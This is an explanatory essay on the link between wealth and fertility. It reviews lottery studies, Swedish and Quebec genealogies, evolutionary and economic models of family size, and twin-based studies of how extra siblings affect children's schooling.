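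Counting the children in a household is no more reliable, because many fathers live apart from some of their children. Hopcroft counted each person's biological children, so a husband and wife could have different totals, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *The More Things Change*. But this method relies on what people report, and women in the NLSY79 reported 7 per cent more surviving children than men did, probably in part because some men did not mention, or did not know about, children from earlier relationships. If poorer men leave out more children than richer men, American surveys exaggerate the gradient among men. Swedish registers are less prone to this error because they identify the father in more than 99 per cent of cases.

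The age at which researchers measure income also matters. An earlier study by Hopcroft compared the 2010 incomes of NLSY79 members, then aged 45 to 53, with the number of children they had. Stulp and colleagues object that income at that age cannot have influenced births many years earlier and is not strongly related to what the same people earned when they were young. They found that wealth was most strongly linked to number of children when it was measured between the ages of about 25 and 35.

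Measuring income just before a birth can mislead in the other direction. Swedish parents receive leave pay based on their previous income, so a couple planning a child has reason to earn as much as possible beforehand. Income at 25 or 30 is also a poor guide to lifetime income, because pay in high-status occupations often rises steeply later. A trainee lawyer may have a modest salary but reasonably expect to be able to afford three children.

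Studies that follow people over time deal with some of these problems. Stulp and Barrett (2015), in *Wealth, fertility and adaptive behaviour in industrial populations*, reviewed such studies and found that most reported a positive effect of wealth on fertility. They considered studies of a single point in time ambiguous. Following people over time still does not remove every difference between the rich and the poor, since people with more money may also be healthier or keener to start a family.

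### What people do when they win money

Lotteries come closer to an experiment because chance decides who becomes richer. In *Fortunate Families?*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026) studied Swedes who were between 18 and 44 when they took part in one of several lotteries. They sorted the players into groups within which prize size was random. In one lottery, for example, they matched each big winner with up to 100 people of the same sex and similar age who held the same number of tickets in the same draw. They used population registers to follow marriages, divorces and births for up to ten years.

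Cesarini and colleagues express their results per million kronor won, or about $140,000. That was more than five times the median yearly disposable income of a Swedish adult in 2010.

| Effect of winning a million kronor | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of marrying within five years, if unmarried | 4.7 percentage points higher | No clear change |
| Children born within ten years | 0.056 more, a rise of about 14% | No clear change |

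Winning seemed to increase marriage mainly among men who had earned less than the median before they won. This supports the idea that lack of money keeps some men from marrying, although the comparison between richer and poorer winners is uncertain. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that extra years of marriage account for about 20 to 40 per cent of the rise in the number of children male winners had. The rest must have another explanation, such as winners feeling able to afford a child they already wanted.

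The estimated increase in births was smaller for women than for men, but the data could not rule out the same effect for both. The gap was clearest among lottery winners over 35, perhaps because women's ability to have children declines earlier. Nothing suggests that winning money made women want fewer children. This fits the view that when higher pay discourages women from having children, it does so mainly because they lose more income by taking time away from work, which is not true of a lottery prize.

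The effect on births is small even for men. The central estimate implies one additional child within ten years for every eighteen men who win a million kronor each, or about $2.5 million in winnings per additional child. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the estimate.

American winners responded even less. Bulman, Goodman and Isen (2023), in *The Effect of Financial Resources on Homeownership, Marriage, and Fertility*, used federal tax records to study people who won state lotteries between the ages of 25 and 44. For each $100,000 won, unmarried winners were about 2.7 percentage points more likely to be married a year later, and about half of this effect remained after five years. Some winners had a child sooner, but after five years total births had barely changed, and Bulman and colleagues could rule out an increase of as much as 0.01 children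 per $100,000. Winners were much more inclined to buy homes, and on average they put about 14 per cent of the money into housing.

Cesarini and colleagues combined these American results with their own and with a study from Taiwan. On average, winning $100,000 led to about 0.01 more children within five years, or one more child for every hundred winners. By country, the estimates were about 0.02 in Sweden, 0.014 in Taiwan and close to zero in the United States.

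A much older lottery had a larger effect. In 1832 Georgia distributed land by lottery, and winners received a plot worth about five years' pay for an unskilled labourer. Over the next 18 years they had 0.18 more children than non-winners, according to a study that Cesarini and colleagues cite. The Swedish million was worth a similar number of years' income and led to about a third as many additional children among men, though over only ten years. The places and prizes differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results are consistent with wealth having had more influence on family size in the past.

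Lottery studies cannot show what would happen if everyone became richer. A winner gains money while other people's incomes stay the same, so he also moves up relative to his rivals. If potential partners care about his rank, giving every man a million kronor would change marriage rates little. If they care whether he can pay for a home, marriage rates might rise. Cesarini and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

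### The difference between rich and poor is small

In Kolk's figures, men in the later cohorts had fewer than 1.5 children in the lowest income groups and about 2.5 at the top. A difference of one child is large when the average is around two. But people with high incomes could feed and house many more children than they have, since far poorer parents in populations that did not limit births had much larger families.

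Very few Swedes use a high income to raise a really large family. Fewer than 7 per cent of the people in Kolk's study had four or more children, and fewer than 1.5 per cent had five or more. Richer people have more children on average mainly because they more often have two, three or four children instead of one or none.

Americans show a similar preference for small families. Stulp and colleagues compared family sizes in the NLSY79 with those expected if everyone had children at the same underlying rate and only chance made family sizes differ. If the average were two, for instance, about 27 per cent of people would have two children and 14 per cent would have none. Among white Americans, two-child families were about twice as common as such a model predicted. When so many people stop at the same number, money can have little effect on family size.

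White men with higher incomes were more likely to have a first and a second child, but less likely to have a third. People with higher net worth also tended to be less likely to have a third child, most clearly among white and black women. Money seems to help people reach a family size that is normal around them much more than it helps them exceed it.

Stulp and Barrett came to a similar view in their review. Most studies that followed people over time found positive effects of wealth, but people still seemed to have fewer children than would maximise their fitness. That number also depends on how the children fare later.

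Bulman and colleagues found that Americans who won more than $1 million in a lottery had only slightly more children over the next five years, even though their prizes averaged about ten times the estimated cost of raising a child.

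## Could a small family leave more descendants in the long run?

In a modern society, a small family probably does not leave more descendants in the long run. Among Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, people with more children had more descendants generations later, and smaller families never left more. People who grew up in small families got more schooling and higher incomes, but they did not have more children than people from large families.

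The idea is worth testing because it would solve much of the puzzle. If two well-provided children gave a couple more great-grandchildren than five who had to share the same money, rich couples would not lose fitness by having fewer children.

### How much to spend on each child

Biologists usually start from a model that Christopher Smith and Stephen Fretwell published in 1974. Simons (2007), in *Selection for increased allocation to offspring number under environmental unpredictability*, counted more than 1,000 citations of it. Suppose a parent has resources *I* and spends *x* on each child, and so can have *I*/*x* children. Let *w*(*x*) be each child's expected success, such as the chance of growing up and having children. The parent's total success is then:

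*W* = (*I*/*x*) × *w*(*x*)

Spending more on each child raises *w*(*x*) but leaves enough for fewer children. At the best level of spending, the slope of *W* is zero:

*I* × [*x* *w*′(*x*) − *w*(*x*)] / *x*² = 0

This simplifies to:

*w*′(*x*) = *w*(*x*)/*x*

The left side is what a little more spending adds to one child's success, and the right side is the average success per unit already spent on that child. Once a little more spending adds less than the average, the parent does better by spending the money on another child.

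The condition no longer contains *I*, so rich and poor parents should spend the same amount on each child, and the rich should have more children.

For example, let *w*(*x*) = 1 − 1/*x*, so that a child who receives 1 unit has no chance of success and a child who receives 2 units has an even chance. Then *w*′(*x*) = 1/*x*², and the condition becomes 1/*x*² = 1/*x* − 1/*x*², which gives *x* = 2.

| Parent's resources | Spending per child | Children | Chance of success | Successful children |
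|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 16 | 2 | 8 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 3/4 | 3 |

If a parent's resources double from 8 to 16, having eight children instead of four can double the number who succeed. Keeping four children and spending twice as much on each produces only three successful children.

The model allows small families if children become more expensive. With *w*(*x*) = 1 − *c*/*x*, the best spending per child is 2*c*, so if *c* rises fivefold, the best family is a fifth of the size. That could explain a fall in births across a population, though the rich should still have more children than the poor. The extra spending must also improve survival or reproduction. A university degree meets this condition only if graduates leave more descendants than they would have without it.

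Children also need their parents' time, not just money. *Multiple resources and the optimal balance between size and number of offspring* (1988) extended the model to plants that put both carbon and nitrogen into their seeds, and found that the best allocation depends on how much of each the plant has. Parents might face a similar problem with money and time. Suppose a parent divides *M* units of money and *T* units of time equally among *n* children, and each child's chance of success is 1 − *n*/*M* − *n*/*T*. The best number of children is *MT*/[2(*M* + *T*)]. With 8 units of each, this is 2. Doubling the money raises it to about 2.7, and no amount of money can raise it above 4. A shortage of time could therefore explain why extra money leads to few extra children, but in this example extra money never makes it better to have fewer.

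### When fewer children could pay off

Hill and Reeve (2005) say in *Low fertility in humans as the evolutionary outcome of snowballing resource games* that earlier attempts to explain low fertility among the wealthy through natural selection had all predicted high fertility instead. A model can predict low fertility among the wealthy only if wealth affects later generations in some way that Smith and Fretwell left out.

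A small family might leave more descendants in the long run because each child inherits more. The anthropologist Ruth Mace, who sets out an evolutionary approach to low fertility in *When not to have another baby* (2014), modelled families that pass wealth to their children. In a hypothetical herding society where a son needs 20 cattle to marry, a father with 60 cattle could set up three sons. If he had six and divided the herd equally, none of them could marry, so he would have more grandchildren with three sons than with six.

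A father with 120 cattle, however, can set up six sons. Inheritance limits his family, but he should still have more children than his poorer neighbour. He would want fewer only if the amount each heir needs rises faster than his wealth. If he has twice as many cattle as his neighbour but each of his sons needs three times as many as his neighbour's sons do, he can set up only two.

For a small family to leave more descendants, children who inherit too little must also fail to have families of their own. This is plausible, since men with low incomes in Sweden and the United States are more often childless. But the effect has to be large, because two children can leave as many grandchildren as four only if they have twice as many children each.

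James Boone and Karen Kessler, in *More status or more children?* (1999), suggested that families who put their resources into status can leave more descendants in the long run because they are more likely to survive a crisis. In ordinary times, these families have fewer children than others. When famine or disease strikes, they get food and safety first, and enough of them survive to make up the difference. At the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, Sergey Orlov built on this work and found that low levels of mortality did not change a family's best strategy. Putting status first became the best strategy in every economic situation only under more severe conditions.

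In their own model, Hill and Reeve treat the accumulation of resources as a contest. They assume that a lineage (a person's line of descendants) is much more likely to survive if it builds up resources over a long time. They look for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no alternative can beat once nearly everyone follows it. The model predicts lower fertility where resources are more abundant and where working harder to gain them would sharply improve a lineage's chances of survival.

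A much simpler contest shows how this can happen. Each parent spends a share *r* of their effort on gaining resources and the rest on having children. If other parents spend a share *R*, let the parent's long-run success be:

(1 − *r*) × (*r*/*R*)^*a*

The number *a* measures how much it matters to be ahead of others. The best share of effort to devote to gaining resources is *a*/(1 + *a*). When *a* is 1, parents devote half their effort to resources. When *a* is 3, they devote three quarters, which leaves half as much for children. Nobody gets ahead, because everyone has made the same change. But a parent who alone went back to half would have twice as many children, each with only (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent, of the usual prospects, so that parent's success would fall by about 40 per cent.

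In such a contest, small families can be the best response to what other parents do, even though everyone would have more children if they all competed less. For the rich to have the fewest children, *a* must be higher for them, so that extra effort does more to protect a rich lineage than a poor one. The winners' descendants must also survive and reproduce better, not just get better jobs.

### Counting descendants in Albuquerque and Uppsala

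If small families leave more descendants within a couple of generations, people with a moderate number of children should have more grandchildren than people with many. Hillard Kaplan and colleagues looked for this pattern among 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Children with more siblings tended to get less education and lower incomes, but men with moderate-sized families did not have the most grandchildren. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) later concluded that people in modern societies appear to have fewer children, and to produce and consume more wealth, than would maximise their fitness.

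A study that stops at grandchildren might miss a benefit that takes longer to appear. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, looked further ahead. They used Swedish registers to find the descendants, up to 2009, of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. This group is more representative than the Albuquerque sample, which they considered potentially biased because it included only men, who were recruited opportunistically.

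They first compared people who had grown up in families of different sizes. Those from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more, and incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. They were also much more likely to enter university. Having few siblings helped most when the parents already had high status.

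Some of these benefits reached later generations but faded. The table shows how much of the variation in education the original parents' status and family size could explain.

| Generation | Explained by parents' status | Explained by parents' family size |
|---|---|---|
| People born 1915–1929 | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| Their children | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Their grandchildren | 1.6% | 0.3% |

People from small families did not leave more descendants. Those from large families were more likely to die young, but they did not have fewer children on average. Over the longer run, people from families of seven or more children had slightly higher estimated fitness than those from families of one or two. Parents of large families thus had many more children, who on average left at least as many descendants each.

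To estimate a person's fitness, Goodman and colleagues calculated how many more children each living descendant could expect to have, given the descendant's age, sex and existing children. They multiplied this number by the share of genes the descendant had inherited from the original person (a half for children, a quarter for grandchildren, an eighth for great-grandchildren, and so on) and added up the results. Suppose a woman's children have finished having children, but she has two grandchildren who can each expect 1.6 more and one great-grandchild who can expect 1.8. Her estimated fitness is 2 × 1.6 × 0.25 + 1.8 × 0.125, or about 1.03.

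The correlation between a person's number of children and their estimated fitness was 0.84. Part of this is automatic, since someone with no children can have no later descendants. But estimated fitness also rose in almost a straight line with the number of children and did not level off even in the largest families. The people in the study averaged 1.7 children, or 2.3 if they had any, so most had far fewer than would have maximised their descendants.

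The study was observational, and people who have large families may be healthier or better able to cope with them. Such differences can hide a trade-off. For example, people with expensive houses often have expensive cars too, even though they can't spend the same money on both. Goodman and colleagues found the same pattern among people from high-status and low-status backgrounds, which makes differences in wealth a less likely explanation. Other differences could still matter, but they would have to hide a very large disadvantage of having more children for two children to lead to as many descendants as four.

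People whose parents had professional or other higher non-manual jobs had slightly more children than those from unskilled manual families. The difference was larger among men, because fewer men from the higher-status families were childless. The advantage had disappeared by the next generation. After that, high-status families appeared to fall behind, mainly because they had children later, so many of their great-grandchildren had not yet been born in 2009.

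Having children later need not reduce fitness when fertility is below replacement. Suppose two lineages each shrink by a fifth every generation. After 150 years, a lineage with 25-year generations has gone through six of them and is at 26 per cent of its original size, while one with 30-year generations has gone through five and is at 33 per cent. Later births slow the decline, though larger families would have prevented it.

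Bolund and Lummaa (2016), in *The effects of resource availability and the demographic transition*, found a similarly close link between how many children and how many grandchildren people had in Finnish church records, both before and after births began to fall around 1880. They estimated that the genetic correlation between the two, which measures how far the same inherited differences affect both, was between 0.79 and 0.92. Genes associated with having more children were therefore mostly associated with having more grandchildren too.

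Wealth no longer gives children much of a reproductive advantage, perhaps because parents can no longer do much to improve their children's survival by becoming richer. In their figures for Finns born in the 1860s, 58 per cent of landowners' children survived to adulthood, compared with 47 per cent of children whose fathers had no land. By the 1940s, survival was 92 per cent in both groups.

Small families make more sense if parents care about how well their children do in life. In Itao's model of the demographic transition, parents try to maximise their children's total economic output, which gives them a reason to pay for education. If they wanted only to maximise the number of their offspring, the best amount of education in the same model would be none.

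### Why Quebec was different

The best evidence that fewer children can lead to more descendants comes from before the transition. In *Human genealogy reveals a selective advantage to moderate fecundity*, Galor and Klemp (2019) studied a genealogy of nearly half a million people in Quebec between 1608 and 1800. People with moderate fecundity had the most descendants after several generations, even though the most fecund people had the most children.

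Fecundity is the biological capacity to have children, as opposed to the number a person actually has. Galor and Klemp estimated it from the time between a couple's marriage and first birth. Most couples in this Catholic population started trying for a child when they married, so a longer wait usually meant lower fecundity or bad luck. Luck is useful here because it is less likely than a deliberate choice to depend on a couple's wealth or ambitions.

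The level of fecundity that produced the most descendants was below the population average, and average fecundity fell over the period. Less fecund couples had fewer children, but those children were more likely to marry and learn to read. *Evolutionary changes played a crucial role in industrialization, study finds* (Kimball, 2019) reports that Galor and Klemp found a similar pattern in preliminary work on Britain between 1541 and 1871.

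An earlier working paper, *The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation* (Galor and Klemp, 2014), explains why a disadvantage to each child in a larger family is not enough to produce this result. If a parent has *n* children, who have *f*(*n*) children each, the number of grandchildren is *n* × *f*(*n*). An extra child reduces that total only if *f*(*n*) falls by enough to outweigh the rise in *n*. If a couple with ten children has an eleventh, for example, they end up with fewer grandchildren only if each child's own family shrinks by more than about 9 per cent.

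In Iceland, people with more siblings had slightly fewer children, but the difference was too small for small families to leave more descendants. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* (Lynch, 2016) covers 167,280 people born between 1700 and 1919, before the country's demographic transition. Each additional sibling reduced a person's lifespan by about nine months and their number of children by about 0.07. Multiplying Lynch's averages by family size gives the approximate number of grandchildren.

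| Children in the family | Average children each of them had | Grandchildren |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.71 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.46 | 12.3 |
| 11 | 2.18 | 24.0 |

If each extra sibling always reduced a person's number of children by 0.07, the number of grandchildren would peak in families of about 20 children. Lynch had no information on wealth, so richer parents with large families could have made this effect look smaller than it was. Galor and Klemp used chance differences between couples, which better protects against that problem, so their result is good evidence that very high fecundity could be a disadvantage in Quebec, even if large families did well in Iceland.

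The Quebec study is much weaker evidence about modern couples. Families in the sample averaged nearly ten children, so even a moderately fecund couple would have had a very large family by modern standards. The fact that such couples eventually had more descendants than the most fecund ones cannot show that having two children is better than having four. Quebec's couples also had no reliable contraception, so some had more children than they could provide for. Modern couples can stop when another child would be too expensive, so those who have four or five are more likely to be able to provide for them.

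The consequences for children have changed too. In Quebec, children who received less from their parents were less likely to survive and marry. In twentieth-century Sweden, such children were likely to leave school earlier and earn less, but they could still expect to have families.

Galor also argues that natural selection for smaller, better-educated families helped to start industrialisation. Selection may have contributed over many generations, but it is a poor explanation for sudden falls in births, such as the one among rich English couples within about forty years. In their working paper, Galor and Klemp estimate the heritability of the time from marriage to first birth at only 0.04. By the standard formula, if the parents of the next generation had taken one standard deviation longer than average to have their first child, their children would take 0.04 standard deviations longer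 than average. The heritability of fecundity itself could be higher, because the time to one birth depends heavily on luck.

### Longer timescales and rare crises

Even the Uppsala study covers a short period by evolutionary standards. O'Brien and colleagues (1994) found that Mormon founders' number of children explained only 12 per cent of the variation in their genetic contribution to later generations. They concluded that genealogies covering only a few generations are a poor guide to long-term reproductive success.

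That is a good reason to be cautious about the exact correlation from Uppsala, but it does not mean that small families eventually leave more descendants. A lineage can die out or flourish by chance, and having more children can still improve its odds. *The effective family size of immigrant founders predicts their long-term demographic outcome* found that early settlers of Quebec with larger effective families did better into the twentieth century. Effective family size usually means the number of children who go on to start families, which would exclude those who never married. The finding is therefore compatible with Galor and Klemp's.

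Boone and Kessler's argument about crises is harder to test. Sweden had no famine during the lives of the Uppsala cohort, stayed out of the Second World War and built a strong welfare state. A strategy that leads to more descendants only if there is a disaster would look like a failure in the Swedish records.

An example, however, shows how large the payoff would have to be. Suppose two lineages start at the same size. Couples in the first always raise three children, couples in the second raise two, and all the children grow up to have families. After *k* generations, the first lineage is 1.5^*k* times as large as the second. If a crisis then strikes, members of the second must be more than 1.5^*k* times as likely to survive as members of the first for their lineage to end up larger.

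After four generations, members of the smaller lineage would have to be about five times as likely to survive as members of the larger one. After ten generations, they would have to be about 58 times as likely, so even if all of them survived, more than 98 per cent of the larger lineage would have to die. More frequent crises would make the strategy easier to sustain. But in Finland in the 1860s, a decade that included a severe famine, landowners' children were only about 1.2 times as likely as landless children to survive to adulthood. The landowners also had larger families, so they had not accepted having fewer children in return for safety.

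An uncertain future can even favour having more children. Lynch notes that when parents can't predict which dangers their children will face, having several makes it more likely that at least one survives. *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* points out that parents in traditional societies could do little about many causes of child death, such as infection and poor sanitation. If extra care does not protect a child from those dangers, high fertility is likely to be the better strategy.

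A small family could still leave more descendants if a future disaster killed nearly everyone except the rich. Its descendants would have to be rich when the disaster came, though, and the size of the family that a member of the Uppsala cohort grew up in explained only 0.3 per cent of the differences in education among the cohort's adult grandchildren. Land or a family firm might last longer than an advantage in schooling, but Goodman and colleagues did not measure either.

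## Why would a drive for wealth and status lower fertility now?

A drive for wealth and status can lower fertility when parents want their children to do about as well as they did, and doing well takes long and expensive preparation. Richer parents then spend more on each child, and may stop at two on almost any income, even though they could raise many more.

Behavioural ecologists and economists both explain small families along these lines. Economists usually take parents' wishes as given and work out how incomes and prices affect how many children they have. Behavioural ecologists also ask why parents have those wishes when acting on them leaves fewer descendants.

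### How foragers turned skill into children

The leading evolutionary explanation is Hillard Kaplan's embodied capital theory. Embodied capital is the skills, knowledge and health that take time and resources to build and later raise a person's earnings (for a forager, food).

Kaplan and colleagues start from how hard it is to get the food that humans eat. Chimpanzees rely heavily on food that is easy to collect, and from about age six they gather as much as they eat. Hunter-gatherers live mostly on hunted animals and food they have to extract, such as roots. Their children eat more than they bring in until late adolescence or early adulthood, and adults don't peak at the hardest tasks until their mid-thirties. Parents and grandparents feed the young while they learn.

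Parents therefore had to choose between having a child pick fruit, which helps feed the family today, and having the child practise hunting, which brings home little for years but much more later. Practice is worthwhile only if skill greatly increases the catch and the child is likely to live long enough to use it. Kaplan and colleagues argue that selection favoured parents who responded to both conditions. They cite research showing that !Kung parents consciously weigh the dangers of letting children forage. The amount children gather also differs between the !Kung and the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, because food is easier and safer to reach in some places than in others.

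Food that went to one child could not go to another, and the mother's body did much to regulate when she had the next one. Breastfeeding and low energy reserves both delay the next pregnancy, as in the explanation of !Kung birth spacing. A family that got more food would therefore tend to have more children. When all wealth is food, people who produce the most food over their lives also tend to leave the most descendants.

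Kaplan and Lancaster (2003), in *An Evolutionary and Ecological Analysis of Human Fertility*, report that people with more resources or power in preindustrial societies consistently had more children. Among herders, for example, the size of a man's family depended on how many wives he could pay for or capture. Selection could therefore have favoured a desire for skill and status, and a willingness to delay or forgo births to gain them, without producing a desire for as many descendants as possible.

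### What changed with wages and schools

The link between wealth and fertility weakened once people could hold wealth outside their bodies. A woman's fertility responds to extra food but not to land or money in the bank. Kaplan and Lancaster suggest that people may have stopped maximising their fitness as soon as they had herds and fields to pass on, long before factories existed.

A wage economy then raised the return on preparing children for work, because employers paid more for skill and skill increasingly came from school. Child deaths also fell. A child who is almost sure to survive needs support through every year of childhood, so the expected cost of each birth rises. Education also becomes a better investment because the child is more likely to live to use it. If survival to adulthood rises from 60 to 98 per cent, for instance, the expected return on the same schooling rises by more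 than 60 per cent.

Parents also gained more control over how their children turned out. Lawson and Mace (2010), in *Optimizing Modern Family Size*, point out that where disease, famine and war are common, luck soon matters more than extra care from parents. Safe water and medicine greatly reduce the role of luck. Lawson and Mace cite a comparison of 15 developing populations in which larger family size reduced children's height more where more people had clean water and healthcare.

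Parents who follow the old rule of investing more when investment brings higher returns will now invest heavily in each child and have few children. They will also find it hard to know how much investment is enough. In a foraging or farming economy, local conditions limit how much extra skill is worth. In a labour market, the best jobs go to those who can acquire the necessary skills with the least investment, so how much a child needs to learn depends on how much other children learn.

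The theory can also explain why the rich often had smaller families than the poor early in the transition. Rich families' children were already more likely to survive, and educated parents could prepare them better for school. Learning builds on what a child already knows, so children who had a good start at home gained more from each year of school. As public schools and healthcare reached poorer families, they too had more reason to invest in each child, and the difference in family size narrowed.

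The theory fits some fertility declines better than others. Kaplan and colleagues emphasise the fall in mortality and the growing rewards for education in the nineteenth century, but the richest English couples began having fewer births after 1780. The return on educating a gentleman's children may already have risen by then, but the theory needs evidence of that.

Kaplan and colleagues attribute below-replacement fertility mostly to delayed childbearing. People spend longer in education, and they take longer to choose a partner because they expect to need two incomes and a stable marriage to pay for their children's education. Some then run out of time to have the children they wanted. Among American women aged 35 to 44 in 1990, those who had not finished high school averaged 2.77 children, those with a bachelor's degree 1.95, and those with a graduate degree 1.43. Kaplan and Lancaster attribute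 nearly all of this difference to later marriage and a longer wait between marriage and the first birth.

In rural Poland, the most educated women mainly stopped having children sooner, so delayed childbearing does not fully explain low fertility everywhere. Low fertility is also no longer confined to the highly educated.

### The economists' budget

The economist Gary Becker compared children to cars and houses. Doepke (2014) explains in *Gary Becker on the Quantity and Quality of Children* that a family that becomes richer usually buys a better car instead of several more cars. Becker thought that parents treat children in much the same way. He used "quality" to mean what parents buy for each child, such as a separate bedroom, music lessons or a private college.

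Becker and Lewis (1974), in *Interaction between Quantity and Quality of Children*, put the idea into a budget:

*I* = *nqπ* + *yπ*ᵧ

Here *I* is the family's income, *n* is the number of children, *q* is the quality of each child, and *y* is everything else the family consumes. *π* is the price of a unit of quality for one child, and *π*ᵧ is the price of a unit of everything else.

The number of children is multiplied by their quality in this budget, so raising either makes the other more expensive. This is called the quantity–quality trade-off. One more child of the same quality costs *qπ*, and one more unit of quality for every child costs *nπ*. Suppose a unit of quality costs £1,000. Parents who buy 50 units for each child must pay £50,000 for another child, while parents who buy 150 units must pay £150,000. Adding ten units for every child costs £20,000 in a family with two children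 and £40,000 in a family with four.

Births can fall as incomes rise, even if parents like children as much as ever. Becker and Lewis consider parents who, if prices stayed the same, would use extra income to improve the quality of their children without changing the number. Raising quality makes another child cost more, so they have fewer.

The multiplication also magnifies small changes. If better contraception makes it easier to avoid a birth, couples have somewhat fewer children. With fewer children, raising the quality of each costs less in total, so couples spend more on each child. That makes another child more expensive and reduces births again. Contraception can therefore reduce births by more than the number of accidents it prevents, which speeds up the decline in fertility.

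In Smith and Fretwell's model, parents stop spending more on a child once having another would bring more descendants. Parents in Becker's model have no such stopping point because they value their children's quality for its own sake. His theory therefore explains how people with these preferences behave but not where the preferences come from.

Children also take up time. If each child takes *t* hours from a parent's paid work at an hourly wage *w*, another child costs *qπ* + *tw*. The second term is an opportunity cost, meaning the pay the parent gives up to spend that time on the child. If a child takes 10,000 hours from paid work, this cost is £120,000 for a parent who earns £12 an hour and £400,000 for one who earns £40. A pay rise therefore makes a parent richer but also makes children more expensive, whereas a lottery prize only makes the parent richer.

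Theodore Schultz, who edited the volume containing Becker and Lewis's paper, thought this corrected Malthus's assumption that the price of children stays constant. Mothers have usually given up more paid work than fathers, so women's wages matter most, although policies like Sweden's reduce the cost. According to Doepke, research on rich countries now often focuses on the cost of women's time instead of the quantity–quality trade-off.

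The budget fits Kaplan's theory better if parents judge what a child needs by their own standing. If couples have an income *I* after paying for their own needs and spend half of it on each child, they have *I* ÷ (*I*/2) = 2 children, whatever their income. The table assumes that a child could survive to adulthood on £10,000 a year.

| Yearly income for children | Spent on each child | Children | Children who could survive on that income |
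|---|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | £20,000 | 2 | 4 |
| £80,000 | £40,000 | 2 | 8 |
| £120,000 | £60,000 | 2 | 12 |

All three couples are equally keen to pass on their standing, and becoming richer only widens their fertility shortfall.

A small change in the rule would alter how fertility varies with wealth. Suppose spending per child is proportional to *I*^*a*, so that the number of children is proportional to *I*^(1−*a*). When *a* is 1, as in the table, income makes no difference. If *a* is 1.1, couples with twice the income have about 7 per cent fewer children, and if *a* is 0.9, they have about 7 per cent more. Slight differences in how parents' standards rise with income could therefore help explain why the rich have more children in some places and fewer in others.

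### Three versions of mismatch

People who call small families a mismatch may mean any of three things, each of which makes different predictions. One possibility is that selection gave us strong desires for sex and status but only a weak desire for many children, because children usually followed from sex and status anyway. Kaplan thinks people do weigh the number of children against investment in them, but that their way of weighing misfires in a wage economy. Others blame contraception for letting people have sex without having children.

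| Version | If contraceptives improve | If good jobs require more schooling | If a couple receive a windfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak desire for many children | Unplanned births fall | Births change little, unless study gets in the way | They spend it on comfort and status |
| Misfiring investment | Births fall if couples already want fewer | Births fall and spending per child rises | They spend more on each child and have few extra children |
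| Sex without births | Births fall sharply | Births change little | They may have more sex but have few extra children |

For the contraception version, Lawson and Mace cite a study by Daniel Pérusse. He found that richer men had sex more often and suggested that they would have more children than poorer men if nobody used contraception. That may be true, but births in Europe fell long before the pill, and this explanation does not show why people wanted to avoid having children.

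Lawson and Mace also cite evidence that people have strong motives to have and care for children, apart from their desire for sex. This rules out the idea that children are just a by-product of sex, though people may still have only a weak desire for *many* children. The small effect of lottery prizes on births fits this view, as does American winners' preference for buying homes. But a weak desire for many children does not explain why family size fell when it did, unless something else had previously made families large.

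In Kaplan's version, richer parents have small families because they have more to gain from investing in each child. If so, they should feel the cost of an extra child more than poorer parents do. Lawson and Mace tested this with a survey of mothers in and around Bristol who gave birth in the early 1990s. Over about seven years, mothers rated how hard they found it to afford food, rent, heating, clothes and things for their child, which gave a hardship score from 0 to 15. A second child added most to the hardship reported by mothers with low incomes or little education, but each child after the second added most for richer and better-educated mothers.

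The result supports Kaplan for third and later children, which is where most modern parents stop. The welfare state may explain it more simply, because it covers many of the basic costs of a poor family's extra child but not the larger house or private lessons that a richer family may want. Evolved ways of weighing investment could still explain why parents want those things so much.

### Do extra siblings hold children back?

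Kaplan and Becker both assume that parents with more children invest less in each, and that this affects how the children turn out. Children from large families tend to get less schooling, but their parents may differ from other parents in ways that affect schooling. Researchers therefore look for families that had an extra child by chance. If a couple's third birth produces twins, they have four children instead of three. Researchers can compare the two eldest children in these families with the two eldest in families whose third birth was a single child.

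Black, Devereux and Salvanes (2005), in *The More the Merrier*, did this with records for the whole population of Norway. Each additional child in a family was associated with an average of 0.18 fewer years of schooling per child. Adjusting for the parents' education and age roughly halved this figure, and also adjusting for birth order nearly eliminated it. The twin comparison also gave an effect close to zero. Later-born children got less schooling than their older siblings in families of every size, so large families had lower averages mainly because they had more later-born children.

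Angrist, Lavy and Schlosser (2010), in *Multiple Experiments for the Causal Link*, reached a similar conclusion in Israel. They used twin births and also the fact that parents with two boys or two girls are more likely to have another child. Extra siblings made little or no difference to older children's schooling, work or earnings, even in communities with large families, although they had some effect on girls' marriages and fertility. These methods measure only how an extra child affects its older siblings, not how being born into a large family affects the youngest children.

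Mogstad and Wiswall (2016) challenged these findings in *Testing the quantity–quality model of fertility*. They re-examined the Norwegian result without assuming that every extra sibling has the same effect, and found that family size did matter. A first sibling might help a child while a fourth does harm, and a single average can hide both effects. Only children in Norway, for example, had about a quarter of a year less schooling than children from two-child families.

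Bhalotra and Clarke, in *The Twin Instrument*, question whether twin births are random. In earlier research on 17 million births in 72 countries, they found that healthier mothers were more likely to have twins, probably because they were less likely to miscarry. A healthy mother's other children may also do better, which would hide any harm from the extra sibling. When Bhalotra and Clarke adjusted for the aspects of mothers' health they could measure, an additional child reduced the two eldest children's schooling in developing countries by about 0.16 years. They also found signs of a trade-off in the United States, but those estimates are less certain.

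Twins can also make siblings look more harmful than they usually are, because parents have not planned for the extra child. *Rationed Fertility* makes the general argument that an unwanted birth leaves parents worse off and a wanted one leaves them better off. A later Norwegian study, described in IZA World of Labor's *The quantity–quality fertility–education trade-off*, fits this argument. It found that first-born sons had lower IQ scores when their parents had an extra child because of twins, but found no significant effect when parents had one because their earlier children were all of the same sex.

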